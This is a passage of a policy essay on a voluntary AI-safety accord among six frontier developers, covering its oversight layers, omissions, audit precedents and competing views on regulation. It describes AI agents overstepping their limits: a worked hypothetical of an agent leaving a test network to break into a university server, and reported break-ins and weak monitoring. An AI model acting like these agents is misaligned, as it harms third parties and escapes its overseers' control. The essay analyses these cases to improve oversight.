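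The clause doesn't settle who chooses the evaluator, what it may see, how long the contract lasts or how often it evaluates, so the company decides these by default. These omissions are more serious than the phrase "partner with", which is an odd way to describe hiring an auditor. The "or" also means that either an accounting-style firm or a research group such as METR would satisfy the clause, though they would look for different things.

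Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor argues that the Accord needs rules for the profession, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments, and established firms tend to benefit from accreditation rules. But both are right that the Accord's text has no such rules, which leaves open how an evaluator can be independent of a company that pays it.

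### The board committee

The last layer is an "independent committee of the board of directors". A company's board oversees its executives and can normally dismiss the chief executive. The committee must "oversee and receive reports from" the teams that run the controls, as well as the internal and external auditors and evaluators. It must also make sure that problems get fixed.

This is the best-designed part of the Accord, because the directors hear from several groups separately. If the controls team reports that an alarm works and the evaluator reports that it doesn't, the directors can see the disagreement before an executive smooths it over. The OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring had written to top executives, who put the release schedule first. With a committee like this, the team running the controls could have reported directly to the directors. A worried individual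 might not have been able to, because the clause covers reports from teams and includes no whistleblower protection.

How well the clause works depends on what the directors do with the reports. Part-time directors may struggle to judge a dispute about whether a monitor can catch a deceptive agent, and a committee that meets four times a year will read about most incidents long after they end. Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, urge boards to oversee more actively. They write for EY, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, but their advice is relevant because a committee could "receive" a report and do little about it.

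### The meetings and the sentence on later law

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly and develop shared standards and good practice on AI safety. These meetings could supply much of what the layers lack, including an agreed definition of "robust" and a common list of what evaluators should examine. But "regularly" could mean monthly or yearly. The page specifies no chair or process for settling disagreements, and it reserves no seats for government bodies, independent researchers or rival companies that didn't sign.

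The sentence on legislation is hedged twice, saying that codifying the measures "may" make sense "eventually". It doesn't require anyone to draft a bill or commit any company to supporting one. It also covers only these measures, meaning controls, audits and board oversight, so a company could welcome a law on all four layers and still oppose a licensing system without contradicting anything it signed. The most useful part of the sentence is that the companies' promise doesn't depend on Congress acting first.

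### What the page leaves out

Seven things that a reader might expect in a safety agreement are missing:

- There are no deadlines in the text. The nearest thing is a general line about resolving issues promptly. The companies have since added dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.
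- No threshold marks the point at which a model counts as frontier or a capability becomes too dangerous. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, by comparison, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.
- "Independent" appears without a definition, for both the evaluator and the committee. American stock exchanges do define an independent director, roughly as someone with no material relationship with the company, but the Accord doesn't borrow that rule or any other.
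- Nobody has to publish anything. In the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had promised public reports on what their models could and couldn't do.
- No government body reviews the results. Trump's ten-person board, which The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes as planned, has no role in the signed page. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, accordingly describes the American approach as still self-regulatory.
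- A company that breaks its word faces no penalty under the text, and there is no procedure for deciding whether it has done so.
- None of the four layers comes with an explicit power to stop a release.

Some of these gaps matter less than they seem to. A board already has the legal authority to delay a product, so the committee's lack of that power may make little difference at a company whose directors are willing to use theirs. OpenAI went further on paper in 2024, when it said its board's safety committee could hold back a model until the company had addressed safety concerns. A one-page statement is also too short to include testing procedures.

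The missing thresholds are probably the worst of the seven. Without them, an evaluator can report that a company's monitoring works, and the monitoring can show that a model has become much better at designing toxins, but nobody has agreed in advance what should happen next. Several signatories have internal policies that tie given levels of capability to stronger safeguards, but the Accord doesn't refer to those policies or require companies to keep them.

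Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report of the White House announcement, gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum oversight standards, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Auditors hired on time may therefore start work before the companies have agreed on the standards for the audit.

### Two older designs: the three lines and the financial audit

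The structure resembles one that banks use to manage risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, popularized it in 2013 as the three lines of defense and revised it in 2020 as the three lines model. The first line is the people who make the product or run the service, who also manage the risks it creates. The second line is specialists in risk and compliance, who set limits, give advice and challenge the first line's decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. External auditors are separate from all three.

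The Accord's internal controls belong mostly to the first line. The internal review team is harder to place. The clause on the board committee mentions "internal" auditors, which suggests that the team is the third line. But internal auditors are normally independent of management and not responsible for repairs, since they would later have to audit their own work. The Accord's team has to make sure that repairs happen, and nothing separates it from management.

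The Accord lacks a proper second line. In a bank, a risk department might tell traders how much they can lose before they have to stop. The Accord gives no group the job of deciding, before a training run or test begins, how much risk the company will accept. The design is therefore better at finding a broken control than at deciding whether the company should be doing the dangerous work at all.

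A financial audit is the closer comparison for the two outer layers. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. At a company listed on an American exchange, a committee of independent directors now hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor. The auditor checks the accounts against common accounting rules and gives an opinion that the company must publish. At larger companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on the internal controls behind the accounts. A public board inspects the audit firms.

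The Accord copies the outline of this system (controls, internal checkers, an outside auditor and a committee of directors) but omits the parts that let outsiders rely on it. It has no published opinion, no inspector of auditors and, as yet, no equivalent of the accounting rules. While investors can use a company's audited accounts without placing much trust in its managers, members of the public who want to know whether its AI controls work would have to trust the company's own account of what the evaluator found.

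Timing is another difference between financial audits and audits of AI controls, and better drafting wouldn't remove it. Financial auditors mostly review a year that has ended, which is tolerable because a company can correct and reissue false accounts, but a break-in can't be undone. An annual audit of AI controls could still find weaknesses before an agent exploits them, but only if the evaluator tries to defeat the controls as well as reading the records of how they performed.

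### An agent leaves its test environment: a worked example

The following hypothetical case illustrates each layer's duties under one reading of the Accord's wording. A company's lawyers might interpret that wording differently.

Late on a Saturday, a company is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. The agent must break into a dummy server on a network that is meant to be sealed, but one machine on the network can reach the internet to fetch software updates. The agent finds this connection, guesses the password of a real server at a university, copies some notes about similar puzzles and goes back to finish its task.

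**Internal controls** have already failed in one respect, because they should have kept the agent out of the university's server. The monitoring may still work. Suppose it flags the connection after ten minutes and the on-call engineer reads the alert on Sunday morning. The Accord doesn't set a deadline for her response or require her to stop the test. A sensible engineer would stop it anyway and save the logs.

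**Internal review team.** The team would have to find out why the network wasn't sealed and why an alert sat unread overnight, and make sure someone fixes both. It would also have to decide what counts as the "issue". Sealing the network takes an afternoon, but the agent's willingness to enter a stranger's server is much harder to fix and might require retraining the model. Since the controls cover alignment, the better reading is that this willingness is also an issue. But a team under pressure could log the network gap as fixed and describe the agent's behavior as a known limitation of current models.

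The **external evaluator** has no duty to investigate this particular incident. It assesses the controls whenever the company has arranged for it to. If it visits in the spring, the break-in may be one line in a long log. If it looks closely, it could report that detection worked as intended and network isolation did not, which would be useful to the directors.

**Board committee.** The directors should now have reports from the controls team and the internal reviewers, and should eventually get one from the evaluator. They have to make sure the company fixes the problem. They could order retraining and delay the launch, or accept a manager's assurance that the hole is closed.

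The Accord doesn't require the company to tell the university, the government or the public. The company doesn't have to warn the other five companies either, though they may have the same kind of update machine on their own test networks and the regular meetings would be an obvious place to mention it. Other laws might require disclosure in some cases.

The company could restart the test on Monday, continue training the model, release it on schedule and keep every report confidential. It would break its promise if it had run no monitoring, if it left the hole open after its own team found it, or if it kept the evaluator's findings from the committee.

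If the monitor instead misses the connection, the controls team has nothing to report on Sunday. The review team or the evaluator might discover the weakness later by staging a fake escape, but the Accord doesn't require either to run such a test. The first person to notice could easily be an administrator at the university, much as Hugging Face noticed its intruder before OpenAI did. The Accord doesn't provide a contact for that administrator, and it doesn't require the company to pass outside complaints to the board committee.

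## The view that the companies can police themselves

In the imagined break-in at the university, almost everything depended on what the company chose to do next. Supporters of self-policing think it should, because the company built the model, can stop a test faster than any official could, and will lose business if people stop trusting it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, quote Trump praising the companies to reporters after the lunch, saying that they "understand that they have to self-police".

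Supporters have made the case mostly in short remarks to the press. According to Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), a transcript with word counts, Trump spoke 3,538 words during the half hour outside the White House, Huang 198 and Amodei 110. This section therefore assembles the argument from the remarks of several people, who don't agree on everything.

### Enough, or just better than a law

They differ most on whether the Accord is enough. Sacks comes closest to saying it is. Basu read Sacks's post about the companies "accepting responsibility" as a declaration of "mission accomplished". That is a fair reading, although "accepting responsibility" doesn't strictly rule out a later law.

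Trump seems to think that AI needs little control. Responding to the September calls for a slowdown, he posted that the only "guardrails" AI needed were a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry* (2026). But he expects ordinary law enforcement to deal with people who misuse the technology. *Tech Execs Try Not To Laugh At Trump On White House Driveway* (Christopher, 2026) includes a voice-recognition transcript in which Trump promises that any "bad actor" will get caught and cites the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

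That backstop works better against criminals than against AI agents that act outside their company's control. When a reporter asked who should be accountable if an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking, Trump replied that the technology was now called SI. The question deserved an answer, because the main federal hacking law punishes intentional access, and a company whose agent strays outside a test usually didn't intend the access.

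Vance's position is softer. He spoke in favor of cooperation on 29 September, but two weeks earlier he had told reporters that the risks concerned him and that "we want to make sure that we regulate smartly", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He wanted Congress and the White House to agree on any regulatory regime so that they could "make it stick". So Vance prefers cooperation to law for now but has not said that the Accord is enough.

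House Speaker Johnson holds much the same view. In remarks his office published as *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), he called the day's consensus-building a "very, very important first step" and said Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel". He promised further deliberation but did not promise a bill.

Huang's and Zuckerberg's positions are less clear. Rugaber and colleagues report that both have played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for the safety of its own products. Both also signed a text that allows for eventual legislation.

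If the Accord fails, Vance and Johnson can support a law without taking back anything they said in September, but Sacks would find that harder.

### What developers know about their own models

Trump's reason for trusting the companies was that "these models are very complex" and that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them. He is right that the companies have the expertise. A developer knows what data it trained a model on, which safeguards it switched off for a test and what tools an agent had at a given time. Even METR's investigators, working inside OpenAI, needed AI agents to get through the records. A federal inspector with a checklist would probably have learned less, and would have needed the company's engineers to explain the records.

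But OpenAI didn't act on what it knew and continued its tests despite warnings from its own monitoring tool and staff. A company can also understand a model's training very well but know little about where its agents have been. In other cases, outsiders such as Hugging Face and Transluce knew more than the developer did.

A supporter can reply that the Accord addresses this, because warnings no longer have to stop with whichever executive is responsible for the launch date. Johnson made a similar point when he said the layers matter because "you need people to be providing oversight and transparency".

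This is a good reply, but it undercuts part of the premise. If an outside evaluator can usefully check a company's controls, the models aren't too complex for outsiders, and it is unclear why those outsiders must work under contract to the company. Private evaluators may well be able to hire faster and pay better than a government agency in Washington, as supporters might say, but the work of Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government body can test these models too.

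Trump's own idea for extra oversight was a committee of about ten people, possibly drawn from the industry. He told reporters that the members "could be from that group", apparently meaning the people who had been at the lunch.

### Rules that go out of date

Johnson made the most concrete case that AI moves too fast for legislation. In February 2024 he helped set up a bipartisan House task force. A bipartisan group of senators published a 31-page statement of principles that May, and the task force published its own principles and ideas for legislation in December. Johnson said much of that work has been "rendered obsolete because the frontier labs are so far in front". He added that consensus in Congress had been "elusive" and that the industry had also struggled to agree.

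The two documents are a slightly odd example, since neither was a law. They show that reports on AI date quickly, but not that a legal duty would. The Accord suggests that a legal duty would not, because its four layers don't refer to any particular model, training method or amount of computing power. If Congress had passed the same 308 words as a law, they would date no faster than they will as a post on Truth Social.

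Supporters have a better answer than Johnson's example, which is that a law courts can enforce needs definitions, and definitions go out of date. California's computing threshold is easy to measure, but engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below it. Six companies can revise a shared standard at their next meeting, while Congress would need another majority to amend a law. A company facing penalties may also do whatever the rule lists and stop thinking about what it omits.

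This is a strong argument against writing technical details into a statute, but a much weaker one against a short statute that sets the basic duties and leaves the details to an agency. The United States regulates aircraft and medicines in roughly this way. Agencies can be slow too, and a supporter may doubt that any of them could keep up with this industry, but that is a separate claim about how well agencies work and needs its own evidence.

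### The race with China

"Whoever wins SI is going to win," Trump told reporters. According to AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), he has urged unfettered development to outpace China and fuel the American economy, and his advisers include Huang and Sacks. Vance also brought up the "long-term AI race" when reporters asked him about calls for a pause.

Supporters of this view object to the delay that licensing would cause. If a license took three months and a company released a new model every four, the company would spend most of each cycle waiting while a Chinese competitor that needed no American license carried on. Supporters fear that the country that falls behind will lose military and economic power it can't easily win back. They also doubt that slowing American companies makes anyone safer if the most capable models then come from elsewhere.

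One objection draws on Trump's own remarks that the United States was "leading by a lot" and that China was "quite a ways back". A country with a big lead has time for some testing. His administration had already accepted some delay with its June vetting framework.

He would presumably answer that slowing down shrinks a lead, and he did say that the United States had to keep China behind. That is an argument against a long licensing process or a pause. It is a much weaker argument against a law that simply repeats the Accord, because an audit takes about as long whether a company volunteers for it or a statute requires it. Legal duties do add paperwork, lawyers and sometimes appeals. Still, if the companies intend to do everything they signed, making it compulsory should delay them little, and a long delay would raise doubts about how much of it they intend to do.

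Johnson denied any trade-off. He reported general agreement at the lunch that "safety and innovation are not mutually exclusive pursuits", and that safety innovation continues as long as innovation does. Companies do learn to control models partly by building them. But OpenAI's newer model behaved worse than the older one in the British simulations, so more capable models don't reliably behave better.

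Huang makes a different China argument from Trump's. According to Fortune (2026), he believes America has the best chance of winning in AI if it is open to competing globally. That is an argument against trade barriers at least as much as against safety rules, and Nvidia would sell more chips if Washington accepted it.

### Vance's Trojan horse

Vance also suspected the companies' motives for seeking regulation. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he said he felt "a little bit weird" about frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them", which seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS notes that he didn't name the companies or explain what he thought they wanted.

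When large companies ask for regulation, the most likely explanation is what economists call regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A company with a hundred lawyers and an established safety department can comply with a licensing rule that would put a start-up out of business. On this view, the regulation that large companies request does little to protect the public, and a voluntary pact does less damage because nobody can use it to keep a competitor out.

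I think someone can consistently distrust these companies in mid-September and then trust them to police themselves at the end of the month. A company can have good reasons to secure its own product even if its reasons for wanting rules that bind its rivals are bad.

But the suspicion also applies to the Accord. The six signatories will write the shared standards. If customers or insurers later treat those standards as the minimum, a start-up will have to meet rules that its largest competitors wrote. Supporters can fairly answer that a start-up may ignore a voluntary standard, though that becomes harder once its customers ask about it.

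### Trust as the penalty for failure

Huang stated the last premise most briefly. Basu quotes him as saying, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned."

This view is quite plausible as an argument about incentives. A hospital that wants an agent to handle patient records will avoid a supplier whose agents repeatedly break into computer systems, and it has several other suppliers to choose from. The companies also have reason to watch one another, because a bad accident at one could turn the public against all of them.

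The American nuclear industry offers a precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and grades them. Utility executives see how their plants compare with everyone else's, and a poor grade embarrasses them in front of peers whose own businesses depend on how well those plants are run. But the institute has always worked alongside a federal regulator that can shut a plant down. The precedent is therefore good evidence that companies can police one another, but weak evidence that they could do it without a regulator.

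A more basic objection is that the people harmed are often not customers. Hugging Face couldn't have prevented its break-in by choosing a more careful supplier, and it couldn't punish OpenAI by canceling a subscription. Customers also can't avoid a careless company if they never hear about its failures, and the Accord requires no public reports.

The financial evidence from that autumn doesn't suggest that the companies were severely punished either. ABC News observes that the technology sector kept driving economic growth while companies disclosed their models' part in cyberattacks. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors on the day of the signing, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. This doesn't show that OpenAI raised the money, but it does suggest that the company was not in disgrace.

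Supporters could point to OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company may have been protecting its reputation, but concern about the model itself would explain the decision just as well. Altman also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This suggests that he expects shareholders to make such decisions harder, which weakens the case for relying on the market to enforce safety. The companies' mixed record on earlier voluntary pledges is another reason for doubt.

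Huang has also suggested that public attitudes should adapt. In June he answered critics who warned of job losses and threats to humanity by calling for "new social norms" and advising everybody to use AI, Fortune reported. People may well become more comfortable with the technology by using it, but they can't learn that way whether a company has secured its test network.

### San Francisco Tech Week

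The administration's approach got its warmest reception at San Francisco Tech Week, a series of events for company founders and venture capitalists held in the second week of October. ABC News described the crowd as "ebullient" about the White House's stance on regulating AI, which the network summed up as "don't do it".

On Wednesday 7 October, founders and funders at an event said the hands-off approach would raise profits for companies building AI-powered defense and security systems. Safety was not their main subject. At a session on "investing in the forefront", panelists praised the government's support for the industry. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose head advises Trump on science and technology, organized the session as part of a series.

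The only speaker the report names from these events is Kyle Stanford, who directs venture capital research at the market data company PitchBook. He told the audience that the government was allocating $1 trillion to defense for the first time, including $13.5 billion for autonomous systems and AI. He said this had brought more capital into defense technology than ever before.

Stanford was describing an investment opportunity, and his quoted remarks don't mention the Accord. The AI share he cited is only about 1.4% of the total, although $13.5 billion is still a large opportunity for a start-up. His figures explain why investors were optimistic, but they are irrelevant to whether companies can control their agents.

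Most start-ups at such events don't train frontier models, so the Accord doesn't apply to them, and many proposed frontier laws wouldn't either. They buy access to models from the large companies or adapt models that others have released. They would gain indirectly from light regulation, through faster releases and fewer conditions on what they can build. Their enthusiasm is better evidence that they oppose regulation than that they have studied the four layers and found them sufficient. People at investor events are also a poor sample of everyone who works on AI in San Francisco.

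On Thursday of that week, three researchers at OpenAI's headquarters said that the company had fired them, and posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". This is only their side of an employment dispute. If they are right, though, it weakens the first premise, because a company can't make much use of its experts' knowledge if they are afraid to speak.

David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said the Accord "is no substitute for hard law" and gave the companies a lot of freedom. He was worried because the time between generations of models is now "measured in weeks". Johnson had used the same rapid progress to explain why Congress struggled to write lasting rules. Robinson thought it meant that serious safety problems would arrive soon, and that the companies shouldn't be left to handle them alone.

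## The view that the Accord is a first step towards law

Dario Amodei wants binding rules too, but he signed the Accord. That day, he called it only "a start". He told reporters that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* also quotes him as saying that if the companies did this right and worked with the president, "we can win safely".

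People who take this view accept the Accord because voluntary checks can begin now, while Congress may need years to pass a law. They also expect to learn from the checks what a law should require. If the companies keep their promises and no law follows, Sacks could still call the Accord a success, but on Amodei's view it would be incomplete.

### Why Zuckerberg signed

The idea for the Accord seems to have come from Mark Zuckerberg. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to the previous week's state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Johnson at the dinner, later talked to Huang, and sent round a draft before the lunch. Huang helped gather support among the guests. The story relies on unnamed sources and Meta declined to comment,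 but two news organizations have reported it.

Zuckerberg's stated reason was public confidence. According to B.T.'s Danish report *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (2026), he said everyone could agree that the American people and the companies' customers need to know that the technology works as intended. Amodei's reason was the danger itself. A safe model that nobody trusted would be a much more serious problem under Zuckerberg's reasoning than under Amodei's.

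Zuckerberg also used the words "a start", but the two men are further apart than that suggests. He went on to describe an accord "that the whole industry could come to", and the next step after that could easily be another voluntary promise. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (Zuckerberg, 2023), he agreed that "Congress should engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards", but those remarks were three years old by the time of the lunch, and "engage" is vague. None of this shows that he wants the four layers written into law.

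His argument still helps people who do, because a legal duty to publish audit results might give customers the assurance he says they need.

Rugaber and colleagues note that the six companies were already taking some of the Accord's steps in some form, or had promised to. This made the document easier to sign, which helps explain why rivals could agree so quickly.

### What Anthropic asked for in June

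Anthropic had set out its own demands on 10 June. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wrote that Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require testing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that he took aviation as his model, where aircraft have to pass technical inspections before they can fly.

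Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for any company that trains models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The Accord's list leaves out automated research.

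Every six months the company would publish a report on the risks its models pose. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version and publish a review, including any disagreement about how large the risks are.

Anthropic wants some way to "block or deter" dangerous releases, but it is less firm about the method. It offers legislators a range of options and suggests they could begin with a lighter one. Under one option, the agency could act only by suing the company, though it might get temporary powers if a catastrophe were imminent. By October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress.

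### OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework

OpenAI had published its plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), eight days before Anthropic. The plan says that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments" and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules.

OpenAI proposed what it calls reverse federalism. States write frontier safety laws first, Congress adopts what those laws have in common, and the federal law then overrides state laws on the same risks. OpenAI thought California, New York and Illinois had already produced enough agreement to build on. Lehane (2026) repeated the company's case on 15 July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

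The other main proposal would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The requirement would begin once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes, but the company would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The White House had just assigned the evaluation of these risks to the National Security Agency, and SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) identified OpenAI's preference for a civilian body as the main difference between the two plans.

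| | The Accord | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary promise | Law with enforceable consequences | Law with civil penalties that rise with revenue |
| Outside checks | An auditor or evaluator, at no set interval | A yearly audit, plus periodic technical assessments | Regular independent evaluation |
| Government testing before release | None | Mandatory for the most capable models | Government evaluators could supplement or replace private ones later |
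| Public reports | None required | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Safety frameworks, test results and six-monthly risk reports |
| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Protection from retaliation | Protection from retaliation, plus anonymous internal channels |
| Power to stop a release | None stated | None for CAISI | Some way to block or deter |
| State laws | Not mentioned | Overridden on the same risks | Overridden narrowly, and only by a rigorous federal law |

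The Accord asks for less than the blueprint on almost every point. One exception is the board committee of independent directors. OpenAI doesn't call for one, though it would have auditors examine a company's "governance structures".

The blueprint also predates the summer's incidents, and parts of it are poorly suited to them. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", but the main model in the Hugging Face attack had not been deployed. CAISI's test, like the June vetting framework, would have come too late. The periodic assessments would have been more useful, because OpenAI wanted them to cover internal monitoring and powerful models that a company uses only in-house.

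### How a promise could become a statute

If the six companies each hire an evaluator this winter, the evaluators will probably ask for different records and produce reports that nobody can compare. At their regular meetings, the companies could then agree on which records an evaluator should see and how to stage a fake escape from a test network. Evaluators would train people in that method and learn what it costs. After a few years, legislators could require a yearly audit to a standard that already works. Companies already paying for audits would have less reason to fight the bill, and might even welcome it because their competitors would have to pay too.

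A critic of OpenAI's blueprint gives this argument some of its best support. Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan found that the audits depend on a pool of qualified auditors that hardly exists yet, and that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself. If Congress overrode the state laws before the auditors and measures were ready, the old rules would disappear before the new ones could work. A few years of voluntary audits could help develop both.

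But Khan also observes that there are only about five frontier developers. With so few companies, government assessors might inspect them sooner, and more independently, than a private profession that has to grow from almost nothing. If so, the country doesn't need to wait for the voluntary stage to finish.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that legislators will learn from the Accord. The Accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results, and without them legislators can't tell which practices to copy and which to avoid. Congress could call executives to testify, but it would have to question them without having read the reports.

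Nothing in the text starts the last stage either. The line on later law refers to "laws or regulations", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The word "regulations" leaves room for an agency to act, but only under a power that Congress has already given it. Johnson, who as Speaker has great influence over what reaches the House floor, stressed on the day that the commitments were voluntary. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the document "sets forth expectations".

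### Two promises that became law, and one that delayed it

In California, safety policies for frontier AI went from voluntary to legally required in about two years. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google followed with their own, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies. On 29 September 2025, a year to the day before the Accord, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Violations can carry a penalty of up to $1 million each.

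California's SB 53 is the closest precedent and a fairly encouraging one, but it mostly required what the leading companies already did. Its drafters could read the companies' policies because the companies had published them. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a tougher bill that included yearly outside audits, which were not yet normal practice, and SB 53 does not require them. The Accord might make audits normal enough for more legislatures to demand them.

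**Financial audits.** By the early 1930s most companies on the New York Stock Exchange already hired outside accountants to audit them, though no federal law required it. After the crash of 1929, Congress considered using government auditors instead. At a Senate hearing in 1933, Arthur Carter, who led New York's accountants, argued for leaving the work to his profession. When a senator asked who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience." Congress required independent audits for companies selling securities to the public and left the work to private firms, which still do it.

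Voluntary auditing made the law workable, because thousands of accountants already knew how to do the job, but it didn't produce the law. Companies had been hiring auditors for decades, and Congress acted only after investors had lost fortunes.

In 1998 Europe's carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to 140 grams per kilometer by 2008. The European Commission held off proposing a binding limit to see whether they would. By 2007 it was clear they would miss the target, and the average in 2008 was about 154 grams. In 2009 the European Union passed a law setting a limit of 130 grams by 2015, with fines for companies that exceeded it. The industry got below that limit two years early, at least in official laboratory tests.

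The voluntary deal therefore delayed a law by about ten years. Its great advantage over the Accord was that it set a numerical target. When the result was 154 against a target of 140, the carmakers couldn't plausibly argue that they had kept their word. The Accord has no such target, so legislators who are waiting to see whether it works may have no evidence except another break-in.

### Rules that suit the companies asking for them

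Vance's suspicion that the companies' requests for regulation were a Trojan horse applies most strongly to this group, because Anthropic and OpenAI wrote detailed proposals for rules that would govern their own market. Axios predicted in June that Amodei's essay would draw accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

Khan argues that audits and government tests would act as a "tollbooth" when a start-up tries to join the leading companies. How much this would hurt start-ups depends on where the threshold is set and who pays, and OpenAI's blueprint specifies neither. Khan is more worried about the measurements the law would rely on, because CAISI would develop them with the companies it measures. A company that helps to define "dangerous" has less to fear from a rule against dangerous models. The Accord's shared standards would create the same problem if they became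 law.

OpenAI had already replied that a law should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law", and should therefore cover only the most severe dangers. As Khan points out, this is a statement of intent, and little in the plan would enforce it. Anthropic's reply has more substance. Its thresholds would exempt nearly every start-up, and a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an evaluator. Anthropic also suggests that the government could assign highly rated evaluators at random, which would make it harder for a big company to choose a lenient one. But the thresholds would also exempt a small developer with a dangerous model. Anthropic concedes that the computing power needed to train such a model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may make more sense later.

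Each proposal would place burdens on the company making it, but may also serve that company's interests. OpenAI's includes several things that any large developer would like, such as a single national rulebook, a tester that can't block a release, and permission to proceed when the tester is late. It also includes yearly audits and liability for severe harm, which few companies would propose unless they saw some merit in them. Anthropic's would expose it to fines and possibly to a ban on releasing a model, but Anthropic may find compliance easier than its rivals because it already publishes much of what it wants the law to require.

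The companies may also have had the election in mind. Three days after the lunch, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic-controlled Congress. A company that expects stricter legislators has a reason to agree to modest standards early and offer them as a model for the law. No signatory has given this as a motive, and a company that sincerely wanted regulation could have done the same.

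## The view that the Accord is too weak

People who think the Accord is too weak often want the same laws as Amodei, but they doubt that his signing it made those laws more likely. Some would keep the Accord and add to it. Others think it does harm because it lets politicians drop the subject. Still others think audits matter little while companies build more capable models as fast as they can. One person can hold all of these views, but they rest on different evidence and call for different remedies.

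### Who decides what gets checked

In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution think tank, Tom Wheeler (2026) argues that the Accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Under President Obama, Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications.

Suppose one company lets its evaluator read the records of every internal test for a year, while another gives its evaluator two weeks with the records of a single released product. Both have partnered with an independent evaluator, which is what the Accord calls for. The public couldn't tell which company had done more, because neither has to publish anything.

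Better drafting could fix that by setting a minimum for what evaluators must see. It wouldn't address the broader argument Wheeler had already made about the administration's AI policy in *The empty national AI policy framework*. "Power does not regulate itself," he wrote. For him, the question is whether AI's rules come from the people who hold its power or from democratic institutions. On that view, even an excellent set of rules is objectionable if six companies can rewrite it at their next meeting, since voters can't dismiss their executives. Supporters of self-policing consider this flexibility an advantage, but it lets companies loosen a standard as quickly as they can tighten it.

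Wheeler ran trade associations for the cable and wireless industries before he became a regulator, so he has seen from both sides how companies argue about rules. Brookings discloses that its donors include Google, Amazon and Meta. Two of those companies signed the Accord, which would give Brookings writers a reason to go easy on it, but Wheeler still criticized it.

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who writes about AI policy, and Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, object that the companies drafted the terms and also evaluate their own work. Reports that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch support the first objection, but it is the less serious one, because industries often write the first version of their own rules, and a rule can be good even if Meta wrote it. The second objection is more serious but only partly true, because the text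 calls for an outside evaluator. How much the evaluator helps depends on whether it can be independent of the company that pays it.

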